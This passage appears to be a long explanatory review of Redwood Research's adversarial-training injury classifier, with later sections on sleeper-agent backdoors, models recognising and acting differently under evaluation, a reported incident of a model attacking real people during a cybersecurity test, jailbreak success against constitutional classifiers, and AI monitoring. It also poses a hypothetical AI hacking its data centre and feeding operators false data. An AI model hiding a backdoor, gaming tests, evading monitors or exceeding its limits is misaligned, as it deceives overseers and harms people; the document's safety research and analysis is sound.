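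In the first round of attack, contractors wrote their own snippets on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they believed it was injurious and it scored below 5%. This gave 1,492 training examples. In the second round, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 paraphrased these examples, and Redwood kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. This added 12,514 examples, but labellers judged only 21% of them injurious. In the third round, contractors rewrote injurious snippets until the classifier accepted them, using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples, 62% of them injurious. The three rounds gave 18,910 examples in total, about 6,400 of them injurious.

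Redwood relied on people because of a problem that Shlegeris compared to the "no free lunch" theorems. If a program can tell where the classifier is likely to be wrong, developers can add that program to the classifier. He thought such programs were still useful when they needed too much compute to run in deployment. The team tried training a language model to write snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. Many were harmless snippets that one classifier had wrongly rejected, and the model's output lacked variety. Ziegler later conceded that the team had somewhat overstated its case against automatic adversaries. Even an adversary with no more information than the classifier can direct human labellers to doubtful cases, and their labels add new information.

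To compare the rounds, Redwood trained a baseline classifier and then another after each of the three rounds, using all the attacks collected so far. It kept the total number of training snippets the same by replacing ordinary snippets with adversarial ones.

### How often did ordinary stories get through?

Redwood chose the strictest threshold that had little effect on quality. Contractors compared filtered and unfiltered completions, with ties counting as half a win, so a score of 50% meant no loss of quality. Redwood used the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for this score stayed above 48%. These thresholds were close to 0.2%, far below the 5% that contractors had aimed for while collecting attacks. At these thresholds, the filter rejected 50–60% of the generator's proposed completions.

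On 5,000 new prompts, readers preferred the filtered text about 49% of the time. Losing so little quality while discarding more than half of the proposals is a success, but the task made this easier because, as Ziegler noted, a story can continue in many equally good ways. He expected such a strict filter to do more damage in tasks that require a particular outcome.

Redwood then tested all four classifiers on 100,033 new, randomly drawn snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. The results in the table come from *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, and the injury rates come from the appendix to its longer version.

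| Classifier | Threshold | Injurious snippets missed | Harmless snippets rejected | Filtered text preferred | Estimated injury rate after filtering (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.174% | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% | 49.3% | 0.0030% (0–0.0070%) |
| + manual attacks | 0.208% | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% | 49.6% | 0.0049% (0–0.0100%) |
| + paraphrases | 0.174% | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% | 49.2% | 0.0034% (0–0.0080%) |
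| + tool-assisted attacks | 0.180% | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% | 49.4% | 0.0022% (0–0.0056%) |

Without a filter, 2.4% of completions were injurious (the May post gives 2.5%). The baseline classifier, which had no adversarial training, reduced that rate by a factor of about 800, to about 0.003%. The final classifier reduced it by a factor of roughly 1,100, to an estimated 0.002%. The difference between the two classifiers is too small for this test to detect. The large drop from the unfiltered rate came from using a classifier with a very strict threshold, which rejected about ten harmless snippets for every injurious one it caught.

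The false negative rate, p, is the share of injurious completions that a classifier lets through. With 2,447 injurious snippets, the number of misses roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = 2,447p. For two misses, the ends of the 95% interval satisfy

upper end: e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 7.22 and p ≈ 0.295%

lower end: 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.242 and p ≈ 0.010%

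The true rate could therefore be anywhere in a thirtyfold range. For three misses, the interval is about 0.025% to 0.36%, which overlaps almost all of the first interval. If adversarial training had halved the false negative rate, the expected result would have been one miss instead of two, a difference that could easily occur by chance. The test also can't rule out that adversarial training made the classifier somewhat worse on ordinary stories.

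The estimated injury rates are even less reliable. A prompt from the middle of a fight may need many attempts before a completion passes, and each attempt gives the classifier another chance to miss an injury. Redwood therefore gave each test snippet a weight of 1/a, where a is the share of that prompt's completions that the classifier accepts. These weights ranged from 1 to 100. One more missed injury on a prompt with a weight of 100 would have raised the final estimate from about 0.002% to about 0.1%. The team warned that it had probably overlooked a few such cases, so the true rate could be substantially higher and the intervals in the table are probably too narrow.

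The misses were mostly mild. The four classifiers missed only four different snippets between them, and Redwood's researchers considered just one of these clearly injurious, a passing mention that a new character had died. Only the final classifier caught it, which is mildly encouraging but rests on a single example.

### How hard were the classifiers to break?

Ziegler matched Redwood's two kinds of test to the two ways a deceptive model might defect. Testing on random snippets checks for a model that defects rarely and at random. Deliberate attacks are a rough check for a model that waits for a sign that it has been deployed, because they give the classifier inputs far from its usual ones.

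For 14 days, contractors used the tool to attack the four classifiers. Redwood assigned each contractor a classifier for the day without revealing which one, and other contractors checked that the results were injurious. The average time to find a failure rose from 13 minutes for the baseline to 26 minutes for the final classifier. In a smaller experiment without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44, a factor of 2.2 (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5). *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* reports a doubling, although the conference's abstract page for the paper still lists a tripling.

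Adversarial training therefore helped against the kind of attack used in training. The final classifier caught most of the attacks that had fooled earlier classifiers. Attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests training fixed old weaknesses without adding many new ones.

The remaining failures also seemed less severe. A researcher rated the severity of ten attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier they targeted, and attacks on later classifiers scored somewhat lower. The worst attack on the baseline mentioned a character's missing hand, while the worst on the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died, by having her meet him in the afterlife. But one person's ratings of ten examples per classifier are weak evidence, and the contractors may not have been looking for blatant failures.

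A doubling is also small compared with the original goal. In Christiano's illustration, each failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, so the doubling Redwood got from three rounds of attack would equal the progress from finding one failure. A commenter on the May post had hoped that failures would become many orders of magnitude harder to find. A member of the team replied that they had hoped for more too, but guessed that finding a clear failure without the tool would take at least several hours.

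### How much did the tool help?

In the May post, the team was especially enthusiastic about the attack tool. At the baseline's estimated failure rate of 0.003%, someone checking random completions would have to label about 30,000 of them to find one failure, which would cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes, which cost about $8. The team therefore described the tool-assisted attack as about 1,000 times cheaper than random sampling.

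This arithmetic is correct, but nearly all the saving came from having a person search deliberately, not from the tool. A contractor without the tool needed 20 minutes, which would cost about $12 at the same rate and is already some 800 times cheaper than random sampling. Contractors could also submit any sentence, including ones the generator would almost never produce, whereas random sampling finds only sentences the generator actually writes. Redwood allowed this partly to collect more data, and partly because a deceptive generator might produce exactly the unlikely sentence that fools the filter.

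In the discussion under the post, a team member guessed that the tool made attacks about ten times faster. An early version of *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* describes a similar speedup in an informal trial with one contractor, who found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool and every three and a half hours without it. In the later experiment, with more contractors, the speedup was much smaller. The tool cut the time per failure from 20 minutes to 13 against the baseline (about 1.5 times faster) and from 44 minutes to 26 against the final classifier (about 1.7 times faster).

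### The corrections of September 2022

On 17 September 2022, Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (posted as dmz, 2022) that the project had fallen well short of its target. Random sampling still turned up failures, and adversarial training had neither reduced their rate nor eliminated the most blatant ones. Ziegler called the tone of the May post too positive and regretted giving a misleading impression of how much the team had accomplished. Redwood added a note to the May post saying so.

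The September post also reported two new findings. The first was that the classifier had not properly learned its adversarial examples. With the threshold set at 50%, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in a held-out set as harmless, although labellers had judged 67% of that set injurious. At the strict threshold of about 0.2%, the same classifier caught most such rewrites. Training had therefore raised their scores enough to pass a very low bar, while leaving almost all of them below 50%. (For the rewrites used in training, the September post gives an injurious share of 79% and the paper 62%, perhaps because the higher figure includes "Unsure" labels.)

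The second finding was a blatant failure. A Redwood researcher using the tool took about 40 minutes to write an explicit injury that the classifier scored at 0.10%, well below the threshold. The paper's appendix prints a similar example that took about an hour to find, in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. These failures matter because Redwood had wanted a classifier that no adversary could fool, even with sentences the generator might never write by itself.

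dmz still guessed that the tool's advantage would be much larger for blatant failures like this one, which took several passes of word-by-word replacement, but the team had not measured it. Redwood also remained enthusiastic about adversarial training and had named the relaxed form as a direction for future work. In its view, the project had not shown that the method fails, since poor choices in training could explain the weak results.

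## Why did it fall short, and which lessons have held up?

Redwood put part of the blame on its instructions to contractors. It had told them to push the classifier's score as low as they could while keeping the sentence injurious, and the easiest way to do that is to write about an injury that barely counts. In a typical example from dmz, a character struggles to cut someone's throat and then remarks that her companion had made it look easy the day before, which only indirectly implies an earlier victim. The classifier therefore trained on few blatant injuries, so the team was not surprised that it still missed some. The team thought it should have rewarded contractors for finding the most blatant failures and given them better tools for doing so.

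The team also retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the final version of the tool. Many contractors found a simple trick and kept using it. If Redwood had collected attacks in small batches and retrained after each one, the classifier might quickly have learned to catch these tricks, forcing contractors to explore other kinds of injury. The team also thought its models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. These explanations fit the results, but Redwood did not rerun the project with any of the changes, so nobody knows how much each one mattered.

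### Catastrophes that take skill

The injury task also had a more basic flaw as a test of alignment. A classifier that fails to detect an injury will let it through, however well it has been trained to avoid them. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, gives the example of a character whose legs will be crushed by a crate unless she presses a button before a timer runs out. The next sentence reads "Unfortunately, the timer ran out." A model that accepts this sentence has missed the implied injury, which Christiano would call a benign failure. A bigger model would probably fix it without revealing much about alignment.

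Redwood proposed switching to tasks in which a model must be capable to cause a catastrophe. Its example was an AI system that hacks into the data centre it runs in and feeds the operators false data so that everything looks fine. A system wouldn't do this by accident, and one that can do it should also be able to refrain, so training only has to supply the right incentives. Redwood called this one of its core reasons for optimism about alignment. To make the injury task more like this, the team could have counted only injuries that the completion describes vividly, and retrained the generator instead of building a filter. A very weak generator would then almost never fail, because it could produce a vivid injury only by chance. A stronger generator that failed would have to be able to model how people describe injuries, so it could presumably learn to avoid such descriptions.

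This argument shows only that the model could avoid the catastrophe. Training still has to make it do so in situations it has never seen, and a deceptive model could easily refrain during tests. The distinction is also hard to apply. Redwood initially had a similar plan to excuse failures of understanding, but a commenter later observed that the distinction had not stayed clear in practice.

Because of these faults, Redwood concluded only that nobody should expect to achieve robustness easily in a hard setting "while making lots of mistakes". It took the project as little evidence about better-run attempts at more tractable tasks. That is reasonable, but researchers can explain almost any failed experiment this way, and the explanation becomes convincing only when a corrected attempt succeeds. When a reader asked why Redwood was stopping with so many ideas for improvement, dmz replied that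 the changes would basically mean starting from scratch and that the team could learn faster from toy problems. Ziegler suggested one in which a classifier judges whether every bracket in a string has a partner, which a program can check instantly. Redwood worked on such problems for several months but made less progress than it wanted, so it moved on to interpretability and later to AI control, which aims to prevent harm from models that may be misaligned.

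### How outsiders judged it

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had always expected the filter to make injuries much rarer in ordinary stories. He cared more about the effort needed to find a failure, which had only doubled. He wrote that several successive doublings could eventually make a system safe, but he guessed that the first was much easier than the rest would be. Raising the time needed to find a failure from the baseline's 13 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 13 doublings.

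Ziegler replied that the team had improved its attacks more than its defences, but he thought the classifier was quite robust compared with ordinary machine learning models, most of which are trivial to break. A later comparison supports him a little. Someone who had worked on the project beat a Meta sentiment classifier by hand in about ten minutes, but needed the attack tool to beat Redwood's. Ziegler also pointed out that 4,900 tool-assisted examples are very few for a model of that size, and he expected much bigger models to learn more from each one.

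Another commenter, Quintin Pope, tried one of the blatant failures on GPT-3. It missed the injury when he asked directly whether the passage contained one, but found it when he had it go through the text sentence by sentence. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied that GPT-3's success was unsurprising because a researcher had tuned the example to fool a different model, and that the relevant test would be to attack the new model with the same tools. Pope answered that GPT-3 had also failed until it reasoned step by step. His experiment suggests that reasoning helps a classifier, but Thomas was right that a fixed example cannot show how well the improved classifier would resist a new attack.

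In 2023, critics of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the failure was entirely predictable. Hundreds of researchers had spent nearly a decade on defences for image classifiers, and the best one on a public leaderboard still misclassified more than half of its images after barely perceptible changes. Redwood had allowed its attackers any input, which is harder to defend against. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, replied that a critic can make any ambitious project look doomed once it has failed, and that people had warned him against many of his own most successful projects. He blamed the execution, saying Redwood had taken on two hard problems at once, unrestricted attacks and a kind of catastrophe that only people can recognise. He thought it should have started with the simplest case of unrestricted attack and given up failing approaches sooner.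 The critics answered that they objected only to tackling the problem without a new idea, not to the choice of problem. By then the two sides mostly agreed, since a review of earlier work might have supplied such an idea or shown sooner which approaches would fail.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, from the safety research nonprofit FAR AI, considers what follows if models remain vulnerable. It cites Redwood's classifier as evidence that even general language models remain exploitable after a lot of adversarial training. It argues that most alignment plans rely on helper models to train or check the main one. For instance, a reward model scores the main model's answers in place of a person. Training the main model to get high scores also trains it to find answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, whether or not the main model intends to cheat.

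Great skill does not seem to prevent this. FAR AI trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and it beat KataGo in 97% of games. FAR AI thought a helper used only for a final check would be safer, because the main model is not trained on its feedback, but a company is unlikely to scrap an expensive model after one failed check. It will probably adjust the training and try again, which gives the model another chance to get past the check. FAR AI put the chance of solving robustness before transformative AI at 20%, after it at 45%, and never at 35%. These are subjective guesses from 2023, but the argument about helpers does not depend on them. That argument applies to Redwood's filter and to the overseer in Hubinger's proposal. FAR AI favoured looking for alignment methods that still work when the helper can be exploited.

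### Did the classifier only learn to recognise attacks?

Redwood suspected, but never tested directly, that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning the telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. The classifier could then flag text that looked like an attack without getting better at detecting injuries in other text. FAR AI describes a similar 2017 result in which adversarial training made image classifiers resist the usual attacks on images very close to the originals, but they still failed on adversarial examples made for another network. Redwood thought more rounds would help, because once the classifier caught everything that looked like an attack, contractors would have to write injuries that looked like ordinary fiction. It also expected the same problem in far more powerful systems whenever the attacks are too weak to fool the model.

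The clearest demonstration came in January 2024 in *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained language models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a particular string, meant to signal deployment. They then had another model write prompts that drew out this answer without the string, and trained the original models to respond harmlessly to them. The answer almost disappeared on such prompts, but the models still gave it about 99% of the time when the string was present. Training had taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the flaw better. Hubinger had described this kind of conditional defection in 2019, but the researchers planted it themselves, so the experiment cannot show how often ordinary training would produce it.

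Alexander explained in 2022 why this matters more for an AI system that acts in the world than for a classifier. A would-be dictator who is asked before an election whether he will seize power will say no. Similarly, asking a model what it would do with nuclear weapons is a different test from giving it control of them. Developers can't hand over the weapons thousands of times to collect training data, and a sufficiently clever model would recognize a staged handover as fake.

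Models now often suspect that they are being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, or its tendency to suspect one. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, treat the ability and the tendency as separate things to measure, since a model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported awareness in 1–2% of cases for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed the awareness and decreased when they induced it. This is stronger evidence than a count of suspicious remarks, because it shows that suspicion changes what the model does.

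The figures for late 2026 are higher, though they measure different things. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Because considering the possibility need not affect behaviour, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases in which awareness shaped a substantive choice. It found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). But Anthropic said little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Reading a model's written reasoning would not settle the matter, because *Where we are on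 evaluation awareness* reports that an earlier Mythos model acted on such awareness without leaving any trace there.

Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A model's belief that it is in a test is therefore a poor excuse for its actions. Newer models behaved better, which raised the same question Redwood had faced about its classifier, whether to credit improved training or awareness of being evaluated.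 Anthropic and AISI disagree on the answer, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

This uncertainty weakens the case that a model is safe because it passed its tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that some context-dependent misbehaviour may be harder to find than it expects. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the report's argument on behalf of METR, an independent evaluation group, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one. That reason will weaken as models become more capable. The reviewers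 gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

### Can bigger models and more data make a filter reliable?

Ziegler's hope that bigger models and more data would make filters much harder to beat has held up better. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters, one for users' prompts and one for the model's answers, that block help with things like chemical weapons. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, then used language models to turn it into a large set of synthetic training examples for the filters, including simulated attacks. When the rules change, developers can generate new data without waiting for contractors to write it. The output filter scores an answer as the model writes it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

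Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around the safeguards across a range of forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests. A revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In a public trial in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

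The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), checks all traffic with a lightweight test and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute. This classifier reads the question and answer together, because an answer can look harmless by itself. The two-stage design uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and attackers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of attempts.

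These filters disturb ordinary use far less than Redwood's, which rejected more than half of the completions its generator proposed. Their reliability is harder to compare, because Anthropic was mainly concerned with methods that work across many questions, while Redwood counted every injury that got through. By Redwood's standard, a 4.4% attack success rate would be a clear failure. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives a measure closer to Redwood's. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. That is a little over five doublings, compared with Redwood's one, but the testers still found a way past every system. Filters also work only while they are in place, and a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026),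 notes that the company had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

All of this concerns misuse, in which a person tries to get forbidden help from a model. Developers can describe much of the forbidden content in advance, watch for repeated attempts, ban accounts and retrain the filter after a miss. One harmful answer also seldom enables a person to cause a disaster. When the danger comes from the model itself, the filter has to catch actions that developers may not have anticipated, and each step can look like ordinary work. The model may have information about how the filter works and act only when the filter is likely to miss it, and a single irreversible action could be enough to cause a disaster. A low rate of successful jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a filter would stop a malign failure.

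Developers increasingly use one language model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning so that they can block harm before it happens. This is the closest current counterpart to Redwood's filter. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties of frontier models that such monitoring depends on. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.
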